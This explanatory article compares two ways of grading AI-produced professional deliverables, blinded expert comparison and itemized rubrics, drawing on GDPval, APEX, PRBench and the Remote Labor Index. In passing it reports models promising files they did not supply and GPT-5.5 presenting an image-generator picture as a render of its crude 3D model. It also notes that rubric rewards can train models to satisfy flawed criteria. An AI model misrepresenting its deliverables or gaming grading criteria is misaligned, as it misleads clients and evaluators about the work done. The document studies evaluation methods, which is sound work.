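# Grading AI-made professional work by blinded expert comparison or by itemized rubric

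## What is being graded, and the two ways to grade it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write legal memos, build valuation spreadsheets and prepare slides for client meetings. To measure how well they do this, researchers have to grade the *deliverable*, the finished work that a client or manager would receive. Someone has to judge a legal memo, because there is no answer key that a program could use to grade it, as there is for a multiple-choice test.

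Graders judge work in two main ways. In a *blinded pairwise comparison*, a grader sees two deliverables for the same task, without knowing who made either, and picks the better one or calls a tie. Such comparisons are the main measure in OpenAI's *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), which is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. With an *itemized rubric*, an expert lists in advance what a good deliverable for one particular task would contain, and a grader marks each item, called a *criterion*, as met or not met. Some rubrics give criteria different weights. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)*, by Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues (2025), grades legal, financial, consulting and medical tasks with rubrics.

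### The widower's question

Fennelly and colleagues published one of their law cases, number 1045, in full, and kept it out of the secret test set. In it, a man comes to a law firm in June 2025. His wife, a musician, died in 2007 and left him everything she owned. She had released three albums, in 1989, 1990 and 1995, under a single contract she signed with Warner Music Group on 31 December 1988. One clause classed her as an independent contractor, and another classed her recordings as "works made for hire", a category of US copyright law in which the employer or commissioning company counts as the author. The widower wants to know whether he owns the copyrights in the recordings and, if he doesn't, whether he can ever get them back. The model gets eight source files and must write a legal research memo of at most 1,500 words, with every citation in Bluebook format, a standard style in American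 law.

The rubric's author expects roughly this answer. The work-for-hire clause fails because the musician was not an employee and sound recordings are not among the nine kinds of commissioned work that the statute allows to be made for hire. She was therefore the first owner, but she assigned her rights to Warner under the same contract, so the widower does not own them today. An author's heirs may cancel such a transfer during a five-year window that opens 35 years after the signing, here from the start of 2024 to the end of 2028. They must serve written notice on the company two to ten years before the cancellation takes effect.

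A program could count the words of such a memo and perhaps search it for the year 2028, but it could do little more. Lawyers can write a good memo on this case in countless ways. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, treats this as the defining feature of open-text answers, since no key can list every acceptable text. Sometimes more than one conclusion is acceptable too. The task's author prevented one dispute by telling the model to treat any argument that the albums are compilations as invalid. Compilations are one of the nine kinds, so a lawyer for Warner could otherwise have argued the point. Real clients don't usually give such instructions. German law examiners face the same difficulty, and Nagl reports that German law forbids them to mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong.

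The widower's case has a modest number of files, with eight inputs and one output. Patwardhan and colleagues report GDPval tasks with up to 38 input files and up to 36 output files, in formats including spreadsheets, slide decks, video and engineering drawings. A grader has to open them all and check whether they fit together. The experts who graded GDPval often weighed structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance as well as correctness. For a memo, a grader might consider whether a partner with five minutes to spare can find the answer on the first page.

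Experts also agree about this less than one might hope. Nagl cites a German study in which 15 or 16 examiners graded each of 15 scripts from a beginners' mock exam. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average. The examiners had a model solution but no scheme for allocating points.

### Two memos side by side

Suppose two memos come back. Memo A is right about the law, including the deadline, but its answer is on the third page and its citations are untidy. Memo B opens with a clear answer and has clean citations. Near the end, its author advises the widower to serve notice on Warner as soon as he can, and in any case before the end of 2028.

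He could lose the recordings by relying on that last date. The U.S. Code's *Termination of transfers and licenses granted by the author* requires the cancellation to take effect inside the five-year window, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Notices of Termination* requires notice at least two years before it takes effect. The window closes at the end of 2028, so a notice served after 2026 would be too late.

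A blinded grader gets the widower's question, the source files and the two memos with no names on them, and decides which memo is better or whether they are equally good. She has to judge for herself how much a wrong deadline matters compared with a buried answer. Most lawyers would presumably choose memo A once they noticed the wrong date, but a grader in a hurry may miss it and prefer memo B because it reads better.

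*Blinding* means withholding the makers' identities so that a grader's opinion of machines, or of a particular company's machine, doesn't affect the verdict. It works imperfectly because models have recognizable styles. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the file names but left the text alone, and they accept that experts may still have guessed who made the work.

Often a human professional wrote one of the two memos. That memo is the *reference deliverable*, and the model's *win-or-tie rate* is the share of comparisons in which graders find the model's work better or equally good. The rate is relative, so a model gets the same credit for beating a careless lawyer's memo as for beating an excellent one. The rate alone doesn't show whether either memo was fit to send.

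### Twenty-two criteria

A grader with a rubric checks each memo separately against the same list of 22 criteria. Three concern form: the work should look like a legal memorandum (criterion 1), it "does not exceed 1,500 words" (criterion 2), and it has "accurate Bluebook formatting for each citation" (criterion 22). The other 19 concern the law, the dates and the advice. Criterion 10, for example, reads "Concludes that the client does not currently own the copyrights to the albums."

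Rubrics come from educational measurement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, calls criteria like these "atomic" when the grader decides only whether the deliverable meets the statement, not how well. The marks then add up to a score, such as the share of criteria met. A stricter summary for a set of tasks is the *all-criteria pass rate*, the share of tasks on which the deliverable meets every criterion.

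So the rubric's author decides in advance what the blinded grader has to decide on the spot, and the grades depend heavily on how well the author does this. Criterion 21, for example, calls for advice to serve notice "as soon as possible, and before the end of 2028", with effect two years later. "As soon as possible" is sound advice in June 2025, but the date repeats memo B's mistake, at least on the natural reading, where 2028 is the limit for serving the notice. If memo B also says the notice takes effect two years after service, it meets the criterion almost word for word. It can also meet criteria 16 and 19, which cover the closing date of the window and the two-year minimum, because memo B's author may know both facts without putting them together. Memo A, which has the correct deadline, then scores no higher than memo B on the point that matters most to the client, and it loses a mark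 for its citations.

One mistake can also make an answer fail several criteria. If a model miscounts the 35 years, the opening and closing dates will both be wrong, and possibly the recommendation too. According to Nagl, German examiners may not penalize such a follow-on error a second time. A grader who ticks each criterion separately has no obvious way to make that allowance.

### Checking a machine against an expert

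An *automated grader* is a language model that gives the verdict or marks the criteria in place of a human expert. Marking criteria is the easier job. Fennelly and colleagues give an automated grader one criterion and the memo, and instruct it to return a 1 or a 0 with a short reason. For most of the 22 criteria, though not Bluebook formatting, the grader needs little knowledge of copyright law because the expert has already written the right answer into the criterion. An automated grader that compares memos A and B has to work out the law from the source files and then weigh a deadline against good prose. Under either method, the grader may show *self-preference*, a tendency to favour output from its own model family.

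To find out how well the machine does, researchers let it grade items that experts have graded too, and count the matches. *Inter-rater agreement* is how often two graders, human or machine, give the same verdict on the same item, and the simplest way to express it is as a percentage. That percentage can be very misleading. Suppose an expert and an automated grader both mark 100 memos on criterion 1, which nearly every memo meets, and their marks (invented for the purpose) fall like this:

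| | Machine: met | Machine: not met | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Expert: met** | 91 | 4 | 95 |
| **Expert: not met** | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | 95 | 5 | 100 |

They agree on 91 + 1 = 92 memos, so agreement is 92%. A machine that marked every memo "met" without reading any would agree with the expert on 95.

*Cohen's kappa* is a correction for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement that chance would produce, divided by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

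kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the graders would agree if each kept their own proportion of "met" marks but assigned them at random. Both would mark "met" on 0.95 × 0.95 of the memos and "not met" on 0.05 × 0.05, so they would agree on 0.905 of them. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, which is exactly what the machine that never reads gets.

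*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) teaches the method with an example of two obstetricians who classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal and agree on 17, or 85%. That percentage is lower than the previous pair's, but the obstetricians' verdicts are more evenly divided between the two categories. Chance agreement is therefore only 0.52 and kappa is 0.69, which means they agree far better than the previous pair once chance is accounted for.

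The problem occurs in real checklists. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a health-care checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. On one item their agreement was 97%, but their kappa (in a version for more than two raters) was 0.027. When almost every answer is the same, there is very little evidence about whether raters can recognize the rare exception, so the low kappa doesn't prove that these raters were careless. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend measuring agreement separately for each category. In the table of memos, agreement on "not met" is 1 out of an average of 5, or 20%, which would matter much more than the 92% to a lawyer who wants to catch bad memos.

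Kappa also has several versions, each with a different definition of chance. If chance means that both graders toss a fair coin, the same table of memos gives a kappa of 0.84 instead of 0.16. A reader can learn little from a kappa without its definition, or from a percentage without the proportion of "met" marks.

Pairwise verdicts need slightly different arithmetic because of ties. Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the human's and 0.5 for a tie. They define agreement as 1 minus the distance between two graders' scores, so a tie against a win counts as half an agreement. An automated grader that called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50%, whatever the experts thought. Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa less directly applicable to such ordered scores, although a weighted kappa exists for ordered scales.

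### What decides between the methods

The most important question is whether the grade tracks quality, and agreement between graders can't settle it. If an expert and a machine both pass memo B on criterion 21, they agree, but the memo still gives the widower the wrong deadline. Nagl argues more generally that agreement with human graders is evidence, but not proof, that a grade is valid. A pairwise grader can notice a mistake that no rubric author foresaw, but she can also miss it.

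The two methods also require different amounts of expert time. For comparison, an expert has to read and weigh every new pair of memos. A rubric takes expert time to write, but the same 22 criteria then apply to any number of memos on the widower's case.

How far costs can fall depends on how well a machine can reproduce the experts' judgement, which has to be compared with how well experts reproduce each other's. An automated grader that agrees with a lawyer seven times in ten looks poor if lawyers agree with each other nine times in ten, but very good if they agree with each other seven times in ten. Nagl finds that studies of automated legal grading rarely report how often the human graders agree.

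The last question is whether the grade can be used to train a model as well as test it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a number called the *reward signal*, and training makes attempts with high numbers more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can often compute this number by checking the answer. Chen and colleagues describe rubrics as a way to extend this training to work that no program can check. A rubric gives a number to a single memo, whereas a pairwise verdict only places one memo above another, so a trainer has to choose a memo to compare against or convert many verdicts into a score. But a badly worded criterion does more harm in training, because the model learns to satisfy it. Rewarding a model on criterion 21, for example, would encourage it to give widowers the end of 2028 as their deadline.

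## Running a blinded comparison by experts

To compare a model's work with a professional's, a researcher first needs the professional's work. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, they picked the occupations with the largest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. That gave them 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and private detectives.

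They then recruited people with at least four years' experience in one of these occupations. Candidates had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten applicants ended up writing tasks. The average expert had 14 years' experience.

### Building the tasks

The experts based each task on work from their own jobs. Each task includes a request and the expert's own solution, which serves as the reference deliverable, and about two thirds also include input files. The average GDPval task takes a professional about seven hours. In one task that Patwardhan and colleagues published, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a PDF manual that shows new and prospective members how to book the club's homes. The concierge gets one Word document with the steps and another with screenshots. The manual must be easy to follow, "professionally branded"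 and suitable for both print and screen.

Each of the 1,320 tasks then went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. A generalist checked that the task followed the project's rules. Someone from the same occupation checked that it was typical of the job and that a colleague could do it with the files supplied. A third reviewer sent it back to the author until it was good enough. An OpenAI model also flagged possible gaps, but the experts decided what to change. All these reviews were of the tasks, not of the models' answers.

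### Ranking unlabelled deliverables

Patwardhan and colleagues hired additional experts from each occupation to grade the models on only 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. Each grader ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables and explained the ranking in writing. If a grader ranked model A's manual above the one the concierge wrote, and model B's equal to the concierge's, model A got a win and model B a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

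The written reasons also show why a model lost. The most common reason for Claude, Gemini and Grok was that they had not followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised a file but did not supply it. GPT-5 followed instructions better and lost mainly because of formatting.

According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), the graders also had detailed rubrics to help them decide. Patwardhan and colleagues describe only the ranking and the written reasons. If Axios is right, GDPval's verdicts are partly based on rubrics, and blinded comparison and rubric grading are less separate than they seem.

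### Turning verdicts into a rate

A model produces a different deliverable each time it attempts a task, and graders differ as well. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore took three deliverables from each model for each task, and three graders judged each one against the human's. Suppose the nine verdicts on one model's golf club manuals (invented here) were these:

| | First grader | Second grader | Third grader |
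|---|---|---|---|
| **Manual 1** | win | win | tie |
| **Manual 2** | win | loss | loss |
| **Manual 3** | tie | win | loss |

The model has four wins, two ties and three losses. Its win rate on this task is 4/9, or 44%, and its win-or-tie rate is 6/9, or 67%. A model's published rate summarizes 1,980 comparisons, nine on each of 220 tasks.

The 1,980 verdicts aren't fully independent, because each group of nine concerns the same request and the same human deliverable. If they were all independent, a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points. If the nine verdicts on a task always agreed, there would effectively be only 220 observations, and the margin would be 6.6 points. The true margin lies somewhere between. A rate for a single occupation rests on only five tasks, so it provides very little evidence about, for example, whether a model is better at law than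 at nursing.

Counting ties as well as wins can considerably change the gap between two models. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports 60% wins and 14% ties for GPT-5.2 Pro, and 50% wins and 21% ties for GPT-5.2 on its highest setting. The two models are ten points apart if only wins count and three points apart if ties count too. Epoch AI, the research organization that published the review, shows the win rate by default in its chart of GDPval results, whereas OpenAI usually announces wins plus ties.

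Ties also raise the win-or-tie rate at which a model matches humans. If two equally good professionals tied 21% of the time, each would win 39.5% of their comparisons and have a win-or-tie rate of 60.5%. A model with a win-or-tie rate of 50% therefore loses more often than it wins, unless there are no ties.

### The scores so far

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in the first round, in 2025, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. In their analysis of time and cost, Patwardhan and colleagues report win rates of 39.0% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for the older GPT-4o.

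Much of Claude's lead came from how its work looked. Patwardhan and colleagues found Claude strongest on formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 strongest on accuracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files but only 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%. Different occupations produce different kinds of files, so layout may not explain the whole gap.

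In another experiment, which better isolates the effect of appearance, Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a long prompt that told it, among other things, to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points, though its knowledge of the occupations hadn't changed. A client would probably pay for tidier slides too, so rewarding appearance isn't necessarily a flaw in the grading. But Brand and Burnham say they don't know what OpenAI does to make graders think like a paying customer and look beyond appearance.

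Scores rose quickly after that. The table combines the 2025 result with figures from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

| Model | GDPval win-or-tie rate | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | Patwardhan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | OpenAI |
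| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | OpenAI |

It is less clear who graded the later models. Epoch AI takes its figures from the public GDPval leaderboard and describes the scoring as a blinded comparison by an expert in the field. Brand and Burnham also list expert judgement as the method, but note that OpenAI had not said how many judges it used after the original paper. OpenAI says GPT-5.4 matched or exceeded industry professionals in 83.0% of comparisons, but that statement doesn't specify who judged them. OpenAI makes six of the eight newer models in the table, so outsiders have good reason to want these details.

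### Once most models beat the human

A model with a rate of 84.9% loses about 15 comparisons in 100. Some of those losses are deserved, and others happen because a grader missed something or had unusual taste. If graders picked the wrong deliverable one time in ten, a model that was better on every task would score only about 90%. Nobody knows the highest rate a model could actually reach on GDPval. Experts agree with each other only 71% of the time. Brand and Burnham add that some tasks may leave little room to improve on the human's work, which would limit outright wins.

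Near the ceiling, the rate stops distinguishing between models. OpenAI sells the Pro versions to people who want maximum performance, yet GPT-5.5 Pro scored 2.6 points lower than GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored one point lower than GPT-5.4. If OpenAI still sampled as it did in 2025, each of these rates has a margin of error somewhere between about 2 and 5 points, so the order of the top four models could easily be due to chance.

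A win also doesn't show how much better the winning work was. If the human lawyer wrote a mediocre memo for the widower, one model's decent memo and another's superb memo both beat it, and the two models get the same credit. This mattered less when models usually lost, because improvement showed up as more wins.

The human's work also gets older, and models tested later may have information the human didn't. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval tasks are written as if from a date that has now passed. One asks for a forecast analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. The human had to guess, but a model with web access in 2026 can look up what happened.

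Patwardhan and colleagues foresaw the ceiling and suggest replacing the human deliverables with those of increasingly strong models. The test could then measure further improvement, but the rate would compare models with each other rather than with people. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, runs a similar version of GDPval called GDPval-AA. As Brand and Burnham described it in February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro compares models' deliverables on the public tasks with each other, without any human deliverables. These comparisons produce a rating like a chess player's. Claude Opus 4.8 led in mid-2026 with 1890, but nobody can calculate from that rating how often it would beat a lawyer.

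### Recognizable styles

Patwardhan and colleagues list some clues that could reveal a model's identity despite the blinding. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. The researchers left these clues in because removing them would have changed the work they were testing.

A grader who recognizes a model's work might mark it down out of loyalty to her profession, or mark it up because she has come to trust that model. Patwardhan and colleagues don't say how often experts guessed the author or whether it affected their verdicts. This would be easy to check by asking each grader, after the verdict, which deliverable she thinks a human made. If the guesses are no better than chance, the blinding worked, but if they are much better, prejudice could have influenced the result.

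### How bad is a loss?

In the widower's case, memo A could lose to a better memo because its citations are untidy, and memo B could lose to it because its deadline is wrong, but each would count as one loss.

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts in the occupation to sort GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human's into four categories. "Catastrophic" meant harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. "Bad" meant unfit for use but not dangerous. "Acceptable but subpar" meant that a client could use the work, although the human's was stronger. The fourth category was for cases where the new expert disagreed with the first and thought the model's work was better.

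About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that were catastrophic. In another 23%, raters judged the model's work to be better. The most common rating, at about 48%, was acceptable but subpar. GPT-5 failed to win about 61% of its comparisons, so it lost with unusable work in at most about 18% of all its comparisons, and with catastrophic work in at most about 2%. Whether 2% is tolerable depends on the job. Patwardhan and colleagues concede that their estimates of time and money saved leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

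The researchers sent only GPT-5's losses for a second opinion, which could therefore only change verdicts in the model's favour. If they had sent the wins too, experts would presumably have reversed some of those, so the 23% isn't evidence that graders had been unfair to GPT-5. The four categories also didn't include "equally good", so an expert who thought the two were tied had to choose a side.

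The lack of ratings for wins is a bigger gap. A model can win with unusable work if the human's is worse, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates don't account for undesirable human deliverables. A researcher could fill the gap by also asking graders whether they would send each deliverable to the client.

### Requests that contain everything

The request to the golf club's concierge names both input files and says what each is for. Brand and Burnham object that this is much tidier than office work, where people have to find the relevant file among many others and know their employer's policies. They also point out that GDPval's tasks involve no back-and-forth with whoever asked for the work. They conclude that a high score would show that people can delegate well-defined pieces of work to a model, which is much less than replacing a whole job.

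The experts who graded GDPval were less worried. They rated 89% of the requests as well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as in real life, and only about 3% as overspecified. But an expert reading a finished request may not notice how many questions she would have had to ask to write it herself.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the context in the requests helps by cutting them to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter versions left out details such as where to find particular data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with these requests when human experts graded its work, and the researchers say it struggled especially to work out the missing context. The scores aren't comparable with the main results because this test used an earlier version of the 220 tasks. The human deliverables were presumably based on the full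 requests, so the test probably can't show whether a professional would have coped better than GPT-5 with the short ones.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) go further in *GDPx*, published in the newsletter SemiAnalysis in November, and call GDPval "woefully inadequate" for today's leading models. They argue that OpenAI designed its tasks before there were real AI agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out long jobs on their own. They were launching a rival benchmark, so they have a commercial interest in the criticism. Still, their results show how much scores depend on the choice of tasks. The best model scores only 12% on GDPx, and almost every model scores zero on its legal and financial tasks. They also admit that GDPval and its derivatives remain the most popular general benchmark in announcements of new models.

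None of this is an objection to blinded comparison itself. Researchers could give experts two unlabelled deliverables for a vague request as easily as for a precise one, although the experts might then disagree more about what the client wanted.

### Would a client accept it?

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI chose a different kind of comparison for their benchmark of freelance work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly by buying past work, with the client's brief and input files, from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include product animations, architectural plans, music and data analysis. They took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, though half took 11.5 hours or less. In one project, the client wanted a 3D model and realistic images of an existing engagement ring redesigned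 with a different cut of stone.

The evaluators know which deliverable is the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues label it the reference and the AI's the alternative, and the evaluators give the alternative one of three marks:

1. It doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the reference, or is much worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the reference, and a reasonable client would accept it.
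3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is better than the reference overall.

Three evaluators mark each deliverable, and the majority decides its score. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that score a 2 or a 3. It resembles a win-or-tie rate, but these evaluators, unlike GDPval's graders, also decide whether the work is good enough to sell.

Without blinding, evaluators can use the freelancer's work as a standard for what is good enough, because a real client accepted it. If the freelancer left out something minor, they are supposed to forgive the AI for the same omission. But they may also expect the AI's work to be bad, especially as their training covers typical AI mistakes, such as garbled text in images. Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics for each project but gave them up because a design could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards.

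They report that evaluators agreed on 94.4% of these verdicts. As with the criterion that nearly every memo meets, this high agreement tells us little, because almost all the AI work in 2025 was unacceptable. If two evaluators had each accepted 3% of deliverables at random, they would still have agreed 94.2% of the time. The researchers' other checks are more informative. They reviewed every deliverable that the evaluators had accepted. Two of the researchers also re-examined a random sample of 50 projects and found no case in which evaluators had wrongly preferred the human's work. They calculate that, with a sample that small, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 5.8%, which is more than the best agent's automation rate at the time, 2.5%.

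Evaluators also compare two AI deliverables with each other, shown in random order with the freelancer's work for reference. They choose the first, the second or a tie. They agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices, and picked opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases. In most disagreements, then, one evaluator chose a tie and another chose a winner.

From these verdicts Mazeika and colleagues calculate Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. They set the human's rating at 1,000, and a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Manus, the best agent in 2025, had a rating of 509, which corresponds to beating the human about 5.6% of the time. The evaluators' direct verdicts put this figure at 2.5%. A single rating for each agent can't reproduce every pairing exactly, so estimates of the gap to professionals may be inaccurate if they rely on comparisons between models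 without a human baseline.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have also risen. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 3.75% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 4.17%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* adds GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, though The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5. In projects, the rise is from 6 to 38 out of 240.

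Part of the rise may be due to more time and better tools. In 2025, an agent that operated a desktop had an hour per session by default. The three newest models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticized the work until it accepted it or the money ran out. But Brand and Burnham report that Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%, even though it already had more time and software than the first agents.

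GPT-5.5 thus matches or beats professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval and in 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The two benchmarks test very different work, so the gap shouldn't be credited to blinding or to the stricter question. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing from the Remote Labor Index because AI could already do many of the projects, and most legal work because it involved personal information, so the index probably contains nothing like the widower's memo. Project length doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the Center for AI Safety finds that models do no worse on the projects that took freelancers longest.

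The kind of file a grader examines probably matters a great deal. For an architectural redesign project, GPT-5.5 supplied a handsome picture of the new bathroom. The picture was supposed to show the 3D model, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the model itself was crude and had no surface textures. A grader who looked only at the picture might well have accepted it.

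## Writing an itemized rubric and adding up its score

A criterion requiring the picture to show the accompanying 3D model could have revealed the problem with GPT-5.5's attractive bathroom picture. But a rubric's author normally writes the criteria before seeing what models produce, so she would have had to guess that a model might make the picture separately from the 3D model.

### From a task to a list of criteria

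The widower's 22 criteria come from the first edition of APEX. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes how experts write such lists for an extended edition covering the same four fields. Mercor, the company that publishes APEX, interviews candidates for 30 to 45 minutes and pays the best of them to take a one- to two-hour test in writing tasks and rubrics, presumably because a good lawyer may still write bad criteria. The 137 contributing experts have at least seven years' experience on average.

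Each expert writes a task based on their daily work, and a reviewer approves it, asks for changes or drops it. Once the task is approved, the expert writes the rubric, which also goes to a reviewer. Language-model tools comment on the drafts, but the expert remains responsible for them. Each finished criterion must be an objective, specific statement about the deliverable that makes sense on its own. Bencheck and colleagues compare criteria to unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for each part of a program.

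The rubric for one of their banking tasks works almost exactly like an answer key. The investment firm TPG may buy a European wholesaler of heating and air-conditioning supplies, and wants to know what it would earn by selling the business in 2028 or in 2029. The model gets a spreadsheet and has to calculate five figures for each year, including the investors' annual return and the fund manager's share of the profit. The rubric has ten criteria, one for each figure. The first lists an annual return of 29.79% and accepts anything from 29.49% to 30.09%, which leaves some room for rounding.

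As with the widower's dates, one mistake could make a response fail many criteria. A model that misses the instruction to increase part of the payroll by 7% a year instead of 5% may get all ten figures wrong.

The first edition of APEX had an average of 29 criteria per task, and the extended edition has just under 15. The new tasks have shorter rubrics, and Mercor also removed excess criteria from the old tasks. Each criterion is now worth about 7% of a task's score, up from about 3%, so a badly worded one distorts the score more.

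### Rules for writing a criterion

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, publish more detailed instructions. Their benchmark, from Scale AI, has 1,100 questions in law and finance and 19,356 criteria, written by 182 professionals. Some of the questions are those an expert would ask, and others are those a lay client would bring. The models answer in a chat window, so there are no spreadsheets or slides to grade. The authors of the criteria had to follow these rules:

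- *Atomic*: each criterion tests exactly one thing.
- *Objective*: most readers would agree on whether a response meets it.
- *Self-contained*: the criterion includes everything a grader needs to decide.
- *No overlap*: a model doesn't lose points twice for the same mistake.
- *Complete*: together, the criteria cover every aspect of a perfect response.

Each criterion must also be correct, which the widower's criterion 21, with its misleading date, is not.

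The author then gives each criterion a weight, a whole number from −10 to +10 but not zero. A negative weight is a penalty for something a good response wouldn't contain, such as a discussion of a section of the tax code that has nothing to do with the question. To keep the numbers consistent, the author first picks one of six levels and then a number within its range:

| Level | Weight | Meaning |
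|---|---:|---|
| Critically important | +8 to +10 | The response fails without it |
| Important | +4 to +7 | Makes the response clearly better, but isn't essential |
| Slightly important | +1 to +3 | Nice to have |
| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 | A minor flaw or digression |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 | A significant error in a response that is still generally valid |
| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 | Makes the response invalid, harmful or unethical |

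A second expert reviewed and edited each rubric, and an automated check looked for breaches of the rules. Finally, experts who hadn't written the task marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", and they found 93.9% of the criteria justified. A typical PRBench question has 16 or 17 criteria, so they disagreed with about one per question. The figure doesn't measure completeness, because these experts were judging the listed criteria, not looking for missing ones.

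First drafts of rubrics are considerably worse than finished ones. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had 38 experts write 80 tasks in consulting, finance, physics and chemistry, with about 31 criteria per task. The experts had to justify every criterion in writing and couldn't use language models at any stage. Even so, reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some point.

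Review missed flaws in two sample rubrics from PRBench. In the first, a man in New Hampshire filmed a police officer from his own driveway during a search of his house, and prosecutors charged him with felony wiretapping because the video had sound. His lawyer asks how best to fight the charge before trial. Despite the rule against overlap, four of the criteria are versions of one argument, that an officer on duty can't expect his words to stay private. Each is worth at least eight points, so a model that misses this argument loses at least 32.

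The same rubric severely penalizes mentioning "pretrial motions or defenses such as suppression of evidence". Yet it gives high marks for recommending that the court dismiss the indictment, and a motion to dismiss is a pretrial motion. Its author probably wanted to penalize generic lists of defences, but a grader who reads the criterion literally would penalize the right answer.

The second rubric is for a bank that wants to keep enough liquid assets during a market shock. One criterion, worth ten points, requires the response to state "all 4 of the following steps", so a response with three of them gets no more points than a response with none. This is a *bundled* criterion, which the atomic rule was supposed to prevent. Splitting it into four would be fairer to partial answers but would make the rubric longer.

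### Standards that nobody states

Clients rarely ask for everything they expect. Chen and colleagues call rubrics that cover these unspoken requirements "implicit-expectation" rubrics, but an expert may leave such requirements out of a rubric because she takes them for granted.

*FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looks for them in finished work. The researchers, from Alibaba Cloud, collected 1,723 public documents written by people in 57 financial occupations in China. They excluded academic papers, regulators' documents and companies' annual reports, because people in other jobs write those. They required at least 20 documents for each occupation, from at least three institutions and spanning at least two years.

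A language model reads each document and notes its structure, depth of analysis and professional conventions. The researchers keep the features that appear in at least 60% of an occupation's documents, which should remove the habits of individual authors. For instance, they keep the standard that a broker's research report always discloses risks, even if the request doesn't mention them. A model then turns these standards into weighted criteria and adds others for the particular task. On average, 65% of a rubric comes from the occupation's standards. A rubric has 38 to 49 criteria, typically including three penalties for catastrophic failures.

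Some criteria are also linked, so a deliverable gets credit for a result only if that result is consistent with earlier steps. With such a link, the widower's memo B would earn its marks for the closing date and the two-year minimum only if its deadline followed from both.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested whether the documents improved the rubrics. They extracted professional standards from documents that the method had not used and measured the share of these standards that each rubric covered. For comparison, a model wrote rubrics with the same number of criteria from the request alone. In 30 occupations whose typical documents are common on the internet, rubrics written from the request alone covered 89.2% of the standards, nearly as many as the 90.7% covered by rubrics written with real documents. In the other 27, where people write mostly regulatory filings, formal methodologies or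 internal papers, coverage was 78.0% from the request alone and 99.1% with documents.

Real deliverables help most where a model has seen few examples. But the test measures whether a rubric includes what professionals usually write, which may not be what makes their work good. If 60% of reports contain the same useless boilerplate, the rubric will include it as a criterion and leave out an excellent analysis that few people attempt. Wang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that no practitioners checked the results.

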